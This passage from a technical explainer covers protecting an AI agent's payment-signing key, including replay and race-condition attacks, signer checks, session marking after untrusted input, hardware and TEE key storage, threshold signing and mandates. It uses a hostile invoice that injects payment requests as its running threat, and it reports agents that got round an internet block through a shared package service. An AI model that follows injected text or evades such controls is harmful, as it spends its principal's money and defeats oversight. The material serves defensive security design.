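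| Nos. 43 and 44, together: €500 each to listed suppliers | €1,500 | One signed, one refused | €2,000 |

The request to pay the unknown account fails only because the account is not on the payee list, since €450 is within both spending limits. The other two refusals depend on less obvious checks.

#### Replays

The second copy of request 41 would pass all three of the company's payment rules. The signer can recognize it as a repeat only by its number. Sambrook and Sovio use a counter that only goes up, so the signer rejects a repeated request.

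Someone could also copy the signed payment and send it to the bank again, which is called a replay attack. The signature is still valid, and the second attempt does not go through the signer. The signed message therefore needs a unique number, and the bank has to keep a record of the numbers it has accepted. In *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, the server marks each payment token as consumed on first use and blocks it afterwards. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports tests with over 25,000 payment requests on test systems, which confirmed that replay attacks work when a service does not check for duplicates.

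If the connection drops before the signature arrives, even an agent that has not been manipulated may ask again under a new number, and the company pays twice. To prevent this, the agent should reuse the old number, and the signer should return the signature it has already made. A manipulated agent can still choose a new number on purpose. The signer could refuse to pay the same invoice reference twice, but the agent supplies the reference and can invent another, which leaves the daily limit as the company's only protection.

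#### Simultaneous requests

Requests 43 and 44 are each for €500, and only €500 remains of the day's €2,000 limit. A poorly designed signer might check request 43 against the day's total of €1,500, approve it, and start signing. Before it updates the total, it checks request 44 against the same €1,500 and approves that too. The day's payments now come to €2,500. Programmers call this a race condition. An attacker who knows about it can send requests in bursts to trigger it.

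*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, includes an experiment with this flaw. Three agents share a budget, and each checks it before calling an AI model and records the cost afterwards. A payment limit can fail in the same way. The remedy is to check the limit and reserve the amount in one step, with no other request in between, as *AESP* does. *APEX* instead calculates the day's spending from payments that have settled or whose tokens have been used, so it would have the same flaw if it could approve two requests before either reached that stage.

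The company could instead divide the budget in advance. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, removes an allowance from one agent when another receives it, so they cannot both spend it. But if two agents each hold €250 of the remaining €500, neither can pay a €500 invoice.

### Reserving the money before releasing the signature

If the signer releases a signature for €500 and crashes before recording the payment, it restarts with €500 in its budget that it has already spent. If it reserves the money first and crashes before signing, the company loses the use of €500 only until a person restores it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the practice of reserving money before signing to two older database techniques: the escrow method (1986), which reserves a quantity before anyone can consume it, and write-ahead logging (1992), which records an action before performing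 it.

Deciding when to return a reservation is harder. *AESP* returns it only if signing fails. Once a signature has left the signer, the agent could send it to the bank at any time, so the money stays reserved even if the agent claims to have cancelled the payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies a similar rule when several agents share a budget across machines. The reservation names the recipient, the action and the maximum cost, and the system returns it only after verifying proof that nothing happened. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, charges the maximum when it cannot find out what an action cost.

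These rules prevent overspending, but they also let a faulty agent use up the whole day's budget by requesting signatures for payments it never sends. An expiry time in the signed payment would help, because once the payment has expired and the bank confirms it never accepted it, the signer can safely return the money to the budget.

### The signed action record

After a suspicious payment, the company will want a log that nobody has quietly edited. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of everything before it. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function, then

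hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two together. Changing or deleting record 57 changes h₅₇ and every later value.

Saboo and Dong's example uses a simpler method, in which each row of the refund database has a signature and a program checks them all. The program detects a changed amount, but as written it would not detect a missing row, because the remaining signatures would still be valid.

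In Ganesan's design, the authenticator records both signatures and refusals, noting which agent asked, under whose authority, for what action and with what result. It signs these records with a key reserved for that purpose and replaces the key at intervals, so that an intruder who seizes the current key cannot forge records from earlier periods. The intruder could still rewrite the current period's records, so copies of the latest hash must exist elsewhere. The authenticator includes this hash in each signature it sends to a service and periodically registers it with a public log. An administrator could still stop the recording, but that would leave a visible gap. Nobody has built this logging system yet, and Sambrook and Sovio's prototype keeps an ordinary log without hash-chaining.

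Such a log proves what the signer did, but the entry for request 43 looks the same as any other payment's even if the request came from an injected sentence.

### Keeping operator commands away from the agent

The checks are useless if the agent can change the rules or approve its own requests. Sambrook and Sovio give the agent commands to list keys, read files, fetch web pages and request signatures. Only the operator's program can use a second set of commands, hidden from the agent, to start a session, set its context, register approved content and approve waiting requests.

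*AESP* goes further by requiring a signature from the human owner on every change of policy, approval and command to freeze or unfreeze an agent. Even if the agent found a way to send such a command, the signer would reject it. (How a company should set and withdraw these limits is a separate question, covered later.)

### Marking sessions that have read outside content

A signer can also be stricter with an agent that has read something an attacker might have written. In Sambrook and Sovio's prototype, the trusted software that fetches web pages marks the session before giving the agent the page. The agent cannot remove the mark, and from then on a person must approve each signature.

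Files on the local disk do not trigger the mark, because the operator is supposed to control them. If the supplier company's email program saved invoices to that disk, the agent could read a hostile one in an unmarked session, unless the operator had set the mark in advance. An agent that could write files could also save a web page and read it back later without triggering the mark, so the prototype gives the agent no command for writing files.

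Marking is also too coarse for an agent whose job is to read outside content. The supplier agent reads an invoice before almost every payment, so a person would have to approve almost every payment. It would be better to mark only the parts of a request that came from the invoice, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, once a model has read several sources together, the only safe assumption is that all of them influenced everything it produces.

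### Payload commitment

If the operator already knows what the agent should sign, the signer can use a simpler check. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the operator computes a hash of the exact content and registers it with the signer. This is called a *payload commitment*. When the agent later asks for a signature, the signer hashes the content it receives and refuses to sign if the hashes differ. This check confirms that a document is the one the operator approved, but a bare hash cannot show whether a payment the operator did not know about in advance is allowed.

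Sambrook and Sovio describe two programming tasks. In one, a developer has reviewed a code change and asks the agent to apply it as it stands, so the developer can register its hash. In the other, the agent has to find and fix a bug. The fix does not exist until the agent writes it, so there is nothing to hash in advance, and their prototype prompts a person to approve the result.

A finished commit in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, includes a timestamp and a reference to the previous commit, neither of which is known in advance. The prototype therefore signs only the file contents and the commit message, so Git cannot verify the signature without further work.

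A company can't register an invoice it hasn't received, but it may know what it ordered. Suppose an employee orders chairs for €480 and registers the supplier and the price at the same time. The signer can then hold the agent to that payment whatever the invoice contains. This would also stop an injected request to pay a listed supplier who is owed nothing, because nobody would have registered such an order. Sambrook and Sovio similarly suggest committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice.

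It would not work for an electricity bill, because the company learns the amount only from the bill. The company would also need to register many open orders at once, but the prototype holds only one commitment and replaces it with each new one. Sambrook and Sovio chose this design because an old commitment left on a list could let the agent sign the wrong document later.

### Fixed rules and an AI judge

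Fixed rules can check whether a payee is on a list, an amount is under a limit or a hash matches, but not whether the company really owes the money or an invoice looks odd for that supplier. An AI model can at least attempt those last two questions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) separates the two kinds of check, placing fixed limits close to the wallet and using confidence thresholds and referral to a person for questions of meaning.

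A fixed rule can still be wrong. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance. The example gateway from Saboo and Dong blocks a refund command unless it contains the text "149.00", the value of the order. A command to refund $9,000 that also mentioned 149.00 would pass, while a legitimate refund of $120 would fail. But anyone who reads these rules can find the mistake, and a developer can correct it permanently.

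*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects using an AI model as a "probabilistic" reference monitor because a model has no readable rule that states precisely which actions it will allow in which circumstances. Without one, nobody can prove that the model enforces the policy. Cryptography also leaves an attacker some chance of success, but mathematicians can tie that chance to problems that people have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. A model's error rate, by contrast, depends on what the attacker writes, and the attacker can keep rewriting it.

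Sambrook and Sovio tried to limit this by giving their judge only the user's instruction, any marks on the session and a few facts about the request, such as the file's name, its size and the start of its hash. Hostile text inside the document cannot reach the judge, but the judge also cannot check what the document contains. The agent chooses the file name, so a plausible name was enough to fool the judge. If the user has only asked the agent to sign whatever needs signing, the judge has no expected name to compare with the file's name.

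For this reason, their judge can block a request, but its approval cannot replace a commitment or a person's decision. They keep the judge because each obvious attack it catches saves somebody an interruption. It adds about a second to each request, whereas the fixed checks take less than a millisecond. For the supplier company, a judge could usefully hold back an invoice that looks wrong, but it should not be able to approve a payment that the rules forbid.

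### A second route to the same key

These checks work only if the agent has no way to reach the key except through the signer. Sambrook and Sovio point out that one line in a settings file could break this condition in their own design by letting Git use the hardware key directly. This is convenient for a human developer, but if the signer uses the same key, an agent that can run commands on that machine can sign a commit without going through any of the checks. The hardware still protects the key from theft. Sambrook and Sovio advise using separate keys for people and agents, and keeping that settings file off any machine the agent can reach.

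Sometimes the second route is inside the agent's own software. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentKernel* that even leading tools for governing agents run in the same process as the agent, where the two are hard to separate. They add that checking the instructions given to a tool does not control what happens if the tool then starts another program.

The route can also pass through a service that everyone trusts. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had blocked its agents from connecting directly to the internet. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got around the block through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. The supplier company would have the same problem if its accounting program could get any payment signed and also accepted jobs from the agent.

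One way to close these routes is for the signing service to reject any request that lacks proof of a policy check. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes that a policy checker issue a record of each decision, and that the signing service verify this record before it signs. The survey warns that this protection disappears if the agent, the checker and the signing service share credentials or run in the same environment, because one break-in could then compromise all three. So the company should list every account and program that has permission to use the payment key, and revoke that permission for all except the signer.

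## Where is the key kept, and what does each place protect?

Even if the company knows which programs are allowed to use the payment key, it may not know who could steal it. A stolen copy is more dangerous than access to the signer, because the company cannot stop the copy from working without the bank's help. The table compares seven places to keep the key, starting with the one where it is easiest to copy.

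| Place | Who can copy the key | Who can use it | Speed and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | Any process that can read the agent's files or memory | The same processes, and anyone with a copy | No delay; after a leak, someone has to find every copy |
| Vault that hands out the secret | Any program that has received it, and the vault's administrators | The same programs, and anyone with a copy | One extra network call; a vault to run |
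| Separate process or proxy | The machine's administrators, or anyone who breaks into the process | Any caller the process accepts | Small delay; settings to maintain for each service |
| Operating-system keystore | Usually the machine's administrators | Often any program under the same user account | Little delay or upkeep |
| TPM, smart card or HSM | Nobody, unless an attack on the device succeeds | Any program that can log in to the device | Slower signing; hardware to buy and replace |
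| TEE | Code inside the TEE | Any caller that code accepts | Small slowdown; new measurements to approve with each update |
| Key split among several parties | Enough of the parties acting together | Enough of the parties acting together | Several machines and extra messages for each signature |

The table's order is only rough, because a well-separated process can protect a key better than a keystore that serves every program the user runs. The order also applies mainly to copying. Fewer people can copy the key further down the table, but the third column improves much less. For example, a hardware device will sign a fraudulent payment for any program that can log in to it, unless rules elsewhere stop the request.

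### Files and vaults

Many agent frameworks guide developers to put API keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to the 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it launches. They and plain files are popular because they need no extra software and add no delay. But if a key leaks, the company has to replace it at every service that accepts it.

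A vault stores secrets in encrypted form and hands them to programs that prove their identity. This removes secrets from files and lets the company change them in one place. But as Sambrook and Sovio point out, the raw key then enters the memory of the program that requested it, and anyone who can copy that memory can recover the key. Some systems never write the key to disk and restrict what the receiving program may do, but a sufficiently privileged program can still read the key from memory.

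A vault also gathers many secrets in one place. In mid-2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets on Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident but cautions that it does not establish that every secret was taken or misused.

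Short-lived credentials limit the damage if they are stolen. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, advises companies never to give an agent a long-lived secret. A token that expires in ten minutes is of little use to someone who finds it the next day. He adds that developers should check what is stored beside the token. A refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, is itself a long-lived secret.

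A signing key does not expire by itself in this way. If a vault gives the supplier agent the payment key for one payment, the agent can keep a copy and use it until the bank stops accepting the key.

### Processes that use the secret for the agent

A separate process, such as the signer, can use the secret for the agent, so the agent never receives it. For services that accept only passwords or API keys, the equivalent is a credential proxy. The agent sends the proxy a request without a credential, and the proxy adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the reply.

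*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a proxy for agents in healthcare. An audit had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, project files and settings files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, each agent runs in a container, a restricted environment for a program, and the proxy runs in a second container beside it and holds all the credentials. The proxy also limits the destination, size and frequency of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but cannot read the keys.

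Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own commercial product of this kind in September 2026. They ran 16 checks from inside the environment where an agent's code runs. The code had only the name of a connection, such as the one for GitHub. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had supplied no credential, and a search of the environment variables and twelve common file locations found none. They then sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. No credential appeared in the replies, so the proxy had not attached one to requests for the wrong sites.

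All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the test was small and run by the vendor. It did not cover redirects, which send a request on to another address and could carry a credential to the wrong place. The testers also found one connection that failed because the proxy put the key in a header, a labelled line at the start of the request, while the service expected it in the web address. No secret leaked, but the failure shows that part of the upkeep is setting up the connection correctly for each service.

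#### Carrying out the whole action

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker, a trusted local program that holds the secrets and carries out approved actions itself. It restricts the agent more than a general proxy, which would let the agent choose destinations and reshape requests. The agent first requests permission for a narrow action, such as sending data of a fixed structure to one address at one service. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in its own session. The broker checks each request against that permission and removes any credentials the service repeats in its reply.

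*CapSeal* also rejects a plain signer for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, on the grounds that misuse of a reusable signing interface is too hard to limit. An SSH login needs a signature at the start of the connection, before the agent has sent any commands, so a signer that approves the login cannot check what the agent does next. The *CapSeal* broker instead logs in itself, compares the remote computer's key with a stored one, runs a single command that fits an approved template, and returns a limited amount of output.

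The same problem would arise if the supplier company's bank required a signature only at login and accepted any number of payments afterwards. The signer's three payment rules could not apply to anything the agent did once logged in, so the signer would have to send the payments itself.

#### Where proxies go wrong

A proxy that adds a credential to any request the agent makes is a confused deputy. Help Net Security's interview also warns against proxies that use one shared credential, because every agent then looks the same in the logs. Thakker adds that putting a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret, although a separate user account or container stops an ordinary process from reading it. Jin and colleagues rely on this kind of separation and exclude attackers who control the operating system.

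*AESP* uses a lighter form of separation for agents that run in a web browser. It puts the policy check, the budget and the signing code together in a web worker, a background program whose memory the agent's code cannot read directly. The protection depends on the browser to keep that memory separate.

Kenney and colleagues also estimated how much a credential proxy reduces eight threats, scoring each out of 25 by multiplying likelihood by impact. They lowered the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, and for prompt injection from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with more authority than the agent needs fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete data can still delete it through a proxy. These scores are the vendor's judgements, not measurements, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers.

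### Non-exportable keys and opaque handles

An operating-system keystore encrypts keys and controls which programs may use them. Some keystores sign on a program's behalf, while others return the secret, which makes them more like vaults. Keystores often give every program under a user account the same access, so if the agent runs under the developer's account, any program the agent starts may be able to use the developer's keys.

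A hardware keystore makes copying much harder. A TPM is a security chip built into a computer, and a smart card is a similar chip on a card. An HSM is a dedicated, tamper-resistant device, usually in a data centre. Programs can use all three through a standard interface called PKCS#11. A signature takes four steps:

1. The signer opens a session with the device and logs in, usually with a PIN.
2. It looks up the payment key by its label and receives a handle, which is just a number.
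3. It sends the device the handle and the message.
4. The device signs internally and returns the signature.

The handle is *opaque*, so it reveals nothing about the key, and it is useless outside the session. Whoever creates the key can mark it as non-exportable, and the device will then refuse to release it in readable form. Malware that copied the signer's entire memory might get the handle and the PIN. It could then request signatures for as long as it could reach the device, but it could not extract the key.

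Sambrook and Sovio's prototype hides even the handle from the agent. The agent receives a random identifier, and the signer uses it to find the matching key in an encrypted table. Someone who broke the table's encryption could try to redirect a request from one key to another, perhaps from the supplier key to the payroll key, but could not extract either key.

Using PKCS#11 does not guarantee that a key is kept in hardware. Sambrook and Sovio developed their prototype with SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore but has no tamper resistance. They then switched to a real TPM by changing one setting. A bank that wants to know whether a customer's key is in hardware therefore needs separate evidence, such as an attestation from the device. The TPM took about 350 milliseconds for a simple signature, compared with about 10 for SoftHSM. The delay hardly matters for supplier payments,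 but it would matter for a service that signs thousands of messages a second.

A company can also rent this kind of protection. A reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, recommended a cloud provider's key service, which signs on request and never gives the agent the key. The provider looks after the hardware, but the company must manage the account permissions that determine who can request a signature.

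### Releasing a key to a TEE

A signer in a TEE cannot simply have its key built in, because anyone who obtains the program's file could read the key from it. The signer has to generate the key inside the TEE or receive it after starting. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to deliver keys that decrypt AI models. The same steps would work for a payment key:

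1. **Measurement.** The company builds the signer's program and computes hashes of it. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software that has actually loaded.
2. **Attestation.** The signer creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a document that contains the hashes and the temporary public key.
3. **Verification.** A key service outside the TEE checks the hardware's signature and compares the hashes with those the company has approved.
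4. **Release.** If they match, the key service encrypts the payment key with the temporary public key. Only the signer inside the TEE can decrypt it.

Untrusted programs on the same machine carry these messages in and out of the TEE. They could try to obtain the payment key by replacing the temporary key with their own public key, but the hardware's signature covers the temporary key, so the key service would detect the change. If somebody removed the €500 limit from the signer's code, the hashes would change and the key service would not release the payment key. Even a bug fix changes the hashes, so the company has to approve new ones for every update.

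#### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, which may already support attestation. But an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account can edit the service's rules and gain access to the key without breaking the TEE.

The company could instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the risk from the cloud account, but the company then has to build a secure service and verify attestation documents correctly, both of which are difficult. The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE, so that it never leaves protected memory. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, and a service that kept its keys in one would have to run continuously to avoid losing them.

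They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a TEE needs a key. If a signer starts once each morning, the company might connect the key service for only a few minutes a day.

#### What an attestation proves

An attestation identifies the code that is running, but that code may still be bad. A signer that mistakenly accepts negative amounts can produce a valid attestation. Somebody has to read the code and confirm that the attested hash comes from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend *reproducible builds*, in which different people who compile the same source code get exactly the same file. If the bank and the company each compile the signer's code and get matching files, neither has to trust the other's build.

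If the code is secret, an outsider can learn that a particular program ran unmodified, but not what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, proposes that a language model inside a TEE inspect the secret code and publish an assessment tied to the code's hash. The outsider would then depend on the model to spot any flaws, so it seems better to publish the code for something as small as a signer.

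### Only the signer, or the whole agent?

A company can put just the signer in the TEE, or the agent as well. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes designs for institutions, describes a signer-only arrangement. An institution loads its policy into the TEE over an authenticated channel, and the TEE checks each transaction against the policy and signs or refuses. The machine's owner cannot read the key but can still read the agent's instructions and the invoices it processes. The owner can also alter the agent's requests, but an altered request still has to pass the same policy.

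The whole-agent design protects more from the machine's owner. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's software, the AI model and outside applications into separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the device's operating system cannot read. Each part can verify the others before they exchange data. This protects the model, the agent's instructions and its working data. In tests, the design added less than 5.15% to response times. The tests used a prototype board because processors with the required Arm feature were not yet on sale, so the figure may differ on finished products.

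A TEE does not keep out a hostile invoice, and attestation does not detect one. The hardware measures the agent's software when it starts, and the sentence hidden in the invoice arrives later without changing that software, so a manipulated agent has the same measurements as one that is working properly. If the payment key is in the same TEE with nothing separating it from the agent, the agent may be able to read and leak the key, as it could with a file on an ordinary machine.

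Hiding the agent's instructions may help a little. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research in which leaked instructions made it easier to tailor a prompt injection. But hiding the instructions does not limit which payments the agent can request.

The two designs can be combined. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine but gives them the lowest of three privilege levels. The software that checks their actions against a policy runs at a higher level, and the processor stops the agents from reading or changing the checking software's memory. Sharing one virtual machine also saves time, because starting a separate one for each agent took about 18 seconds.

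The supplier company's choice depends on whom it distrusts. If it owns the machine and worries mainly about hostile invoices, running only the signer in a TEE protects the key and keeps the trusted code small. If it rents the machine and its invoices are confidential, it may want to protect the agent too, but it still needs a barrier between the agent and the signer.

### Splitting the key among several parties

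In all the places so far, one component has the whole key at some point. *Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key so that no single party has it. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Choose a random number, say 3, and use the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x mod 17,

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three people receive f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14.

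Any two of these shares determine the line. The first two give a slope of 11 − 8 = 3, so the value at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third give a slope of (14 − 8)/2 = 3 and the same answer, as do the second and third. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through f(1) = 8 can reach any of the 17 possible keys. Real keys are usually far larger, often more than 70 digits long.

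#### Signing without reassembling the key

The three people could combine two shares whenever they wanted to sign. But the machine that combined them would briefly contain the whole key, and malware on it could copy the key, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it. In *threshold signing*, each party uses its own share to compute a partial signature, and the parties combine the partial signatures instead of the shares.

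The toy numbers show how this can work. Let the signature on a message m be the key times m, modulo 17. For m = 4, the correct signature is 5 × 4 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. The first party uses its share, 8, to compute 8 × 4 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17. The second uses its share, 11, to compute 11 × 4 = 44, which is 10. The key equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Applying the same formula to the partial signatures gives 2 × 15 − 10 = 20, or 3 modulo 17, which is the correct signature, obtained without anyone calculating the key.

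This toy signature isn't secure, because anyone can divide it by m to find the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. The BLS scheme is otherwise much like the toy. ECDSA, which is more widely used, has a less convenient formula, so the parties have to exchange more messages for each signature.

The parties can also generate their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists anywhere. If one person creates the key and then divides it, that person's machine has held a complete copy.

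#### Who should hold the shares?

The Ethereum forum post proposes running several copies of an agent on different servers and giving each a share of the key. The copies agree on a transaction and sign it together. If an attacker takes over a minority of the servers, the key remains safe. But the user pays to run the model several times, and the copies may disagree about legitimate transactions because a model's output varies. They may also all read the same hostile invoice and approve the payment.

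*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes a better division for this problem. A policy service holds one share of the key and joins in signing only if the transaction obeys the rules, which gives it a veto. The supplier company could give one share to the agent, give another to the policy service, keep a third in a safe, and require any two shares to sign. The agent could not make a payment without the policy service. An attacker who broke into only the policy service could not make one either, which is an advantage over a single signer. But the policy service would lose its veto if the agent obtained the share in the safe.

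### Backup, recovery and rotation

Sambrook and Sovio note that a hardware device can import a key and make it non-exportable, but that the strongest guarantee applies only to keys generated on the device. An imported key has existed somewhere else, and the device cannot show that nobody kept a copy. According to IPTF, however, a TEE without a good source of random numbers may generate a key that an attacker can guess, so it is safer to import one created elsewhere under controlled conditions.

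If nobody can export a key, nobody can back it up in the ordinary way, so the key is lost if the device fails. This is an inconvenience for the supplier company, which can generate a new key and register the new public key with the bank. Old signatures can still be verified with the old public key. But in a simple cryptocurrency wallet, the key may be the only way to move the money, so losing the key can mean losing the money.

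If the relying party allows it, the simplest solution is a second device with its own key, which the company registers in advance. Neither key leaves its device. Ganesan's design also avoids copying keys. When an agent's work moves from a laptop to the cloud, the laptop's key stays on the laptop, and the cloud agent receives a new credential with narrower authority.

If the company must be able to restore the same key, somebody has to control a copy. Some hardware devices can encrypt a key so that only another approved device can load it. Anyone who can approve a device can then export the key. The company could also give Shamir shares of the key to several people. The machine that combines the shares will have the whole key, so combining them is more acceptable for a rare recovery than for daily signing. The company should combine them inside the replacement device if it can.

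*AESP* derives each agent's key from one master key that belongs to the human owner, using a different index for each agent. If the derivation is repeatable, the owner can restore every agent's key from a backup of the master key, but a thief who obtains the master key can derive them too.

Whichever method the company uses, the comparison of storage places should include the backup. If a payment key is in an HSM but an unencrypted copy is on a memory stick, the key is only as hard to steal as the memory stick.

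Restoring a signer from a backup can also restore an out-of-date running total. Suppose the company backs up the TEE's stored data at 9 a.m., when the day's total T is zero, and restores it at 3 p.m., after €1,700 of payments. The signer would then allow another €2,000. An attacker could restore an old backup on purpose. IPTF therefore requires protection against old data, including records outside the TEE that show when the data inside is out of date.

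#### Replacing keys

*Rotation* means replacing a key at intervals. It limits how long an undetected copy remains useful, provided that the relying party stops accepting the old key. The company registers the new public key with the bank, starts signing with the new private key, waits for payments signed with the old key to arrive, and then has the bank remove the old public key.

How often to do this depends on the key's job. Ganesan's design has four kinds of key:

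- The human approver's passkey is long-lived.
- The authenticator's identity key lasts as long as the device or cloud environment.
- An agent's credential key for a particular service lasts for one task in the cloud. On a local machine it lasts until its permission expires or somebody withdraws it.
- The key that signs the action log changes at regular intervals.

The parties can replace the shares of a split key without changing the key. In the toy example, they could add 6x to the line, which is zero at x = 0. The first share becomes 8 + 6 = 14, the second becomes 11 + 12 = 23, which leaves 6, and the third becomes 14 + 18 = 32, which leaves 15. The new first two shares still give 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which leaves 5. But a thief with the old first share and the new second one would calculate 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, which is not the key. The public key stays the same, so the bank does not need to do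 anything. Replacing the shares helps only if the thief had fewer than two from the same period, because two old shares still reveal the key.

### Four assurance levels

A bank that receives a signature cannot normally tell which of these places the key is in. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design dated November 2026, would tell the relying party which of its four assurance levels applies. The table adds the hardware that qualifies for each:

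| Level | Protection of the key | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | A key in an ordinary file |
| AL1 | A platform keystore without hardware isolation, or only an identity issued by the cloud provider | An operating-system keystore |
| AL2 | Dedicated security hardware, with the machine's other software not isolated | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox |
| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with measurement of the runtime that launches the agent | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro, Arm CCA |

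Hardware makers use different attestation formats. The authenticator would translate them into a common format, and a verifier would assess the evidence, so each relying party could write simple rules. For example, a package registry might require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes software. A developer's laptop would typically reach AL2 and a confidential cloud machine AL3. If a service accepts only ordinary bearer tokens, the authenticator could obtain one and keep it from the model, but it would record the action at AL1 or below.

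Sending only a level also reveals less than sending the full attestation, which several services could use to recognise the same device. Ganesan calls this a partial solution to the privacy problem.

The single scale combines how hard the key is to copy with whether the agent's code is isolated, so a signer-only TEE does not fit neatly into AL2 or AL3. The scale also has no separate level for a key split among several parties. AL3 is not better than AL2 against every attacker. IPTF treats HSMs as the standard for resisting physical tampering and TEEs as an addition to them, so a bank worried about someone opening the machine might prefer a customer whose key is in an HSM, even though a TEE could qualify for the higher level.

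## How is the agent's authority limited, delegated and withdrawn?

Wherever the supplier company keeps its payment key, somebody has to choose the rules for using it, put them in a form a machine can check, and be able to withdraw them. So far these rules have been settings inside the signer. The bank cannot see those settings, so it cannot tell whether a payment breaks the rules or whether anybody at the company agreed to them.

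A *mandate* lets parties outside the signer see the rules. The finance manager signs a statement of what the agent's key may do and until when. The bank receives a copy and can check each request against it.

### A mandate, field by field

The mandate in Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, has seven fields. The supplier company could fill them in like this:

| Field | Supplier company's entry |
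|---|---|
| Agent's key | A thumbprint, which is a hash of the agent's public key |
| Signer and minimum assurance level | The company's signer, at AL2 or higher |
| Relying parties | The bank |
| Actions | Payments of up to €1,000 to approved payees |
| Actions that need fresh approval | Any payment over €500 |
| Delegation to other agents | Allowed |
| Expiry | 31 December |

The thumbprint ties the mandate to one key, so a different agent cannot use it. To specify the permitted actions, Ganesan uses Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth standard for describing a permission with structured fields such as an amount and an account. Older OAuth permissions are often a single word, such as "payments", which cannot express a limit of €500.

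Somebody previously had to pay the €620 invoice by hand. With the fresh-approval field, the agent can request the payment and the signer asks the finance manager to approve it. A mandate could also state the daily limit of €2,000, but the signer or the bank would still have to track the running total, because the mandate does not change with each payment.

#### Signing it with a passkey

At an ordinary login, a passkey signs the website's random challenge. Ganesan replaces that challenge with the hash of the mandate:

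1. The signer drafts the mandate and shows the manager a version in plain language, on the computer or on her phone.
2. It computes the mandate's hash and sends it to her passkey as the challenge.
3. She unlocks the passkey, which signs the hash together with flags that record that a person was present.
4. The bank checks her signature and stores the mandate with the agent's public key.

The passkey needs no new software because it handles the request as an ordinary login. But this means it signs 32 bytes it cannot interpret, which a careful signer refuses to do. If the program in step 1 displayed a limit of €1,000 but sent the hash of a mandate for €100,000, the manager's signature would be valid for the larger amount. The program that shows her the mandate is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

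Each time the agent's key logs in to the bank or authorises an action, the signature covers the mandate's hash, the action, the bank's challenge, a counter and two flags. One flag means that the action is within the mandate. The other means that a human approved this particular action. For the €620 invoice, the manager's passkey signs a hash of that one request, so nobody can reuse her approval for another payment. (Whether she reads the request first is a separate problem.)

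The bank repeats the checks itself and also checks that the counter has gone up. If it hasn't, the bank assumes that somebody has cloned the key and revokes it. The bank could also revoke an honest agent's key, because if the signer signs two requests in quick succession and the network delivers the second one first, the bank will see the counter go down.

### Tokens that work only with a key

Most online services expect an access token with each request, so Ganesan has the bank issue one after it has checked the agent's signature. The token is short-lived, and it works only with the agent's key. The mechanism is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares an ordinary bearer token to cash. A DPoP token works differently:

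1. The signer proves to the token server that it has the private key.
2. The token server puts the thumbprint of the matching public key into the token.
3. For each request, the signer makes a new signature, called a proof, over the web address, the type of request, the time and a number that it never uses again.
4. The service checks that the proof matches the key named in the token, and that it is recent and new.

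A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot make the proof, so the token is useless to them. Stealing an old proof as well does not help much, because it is valid for only one address and the service can recognise that its number has already been used.

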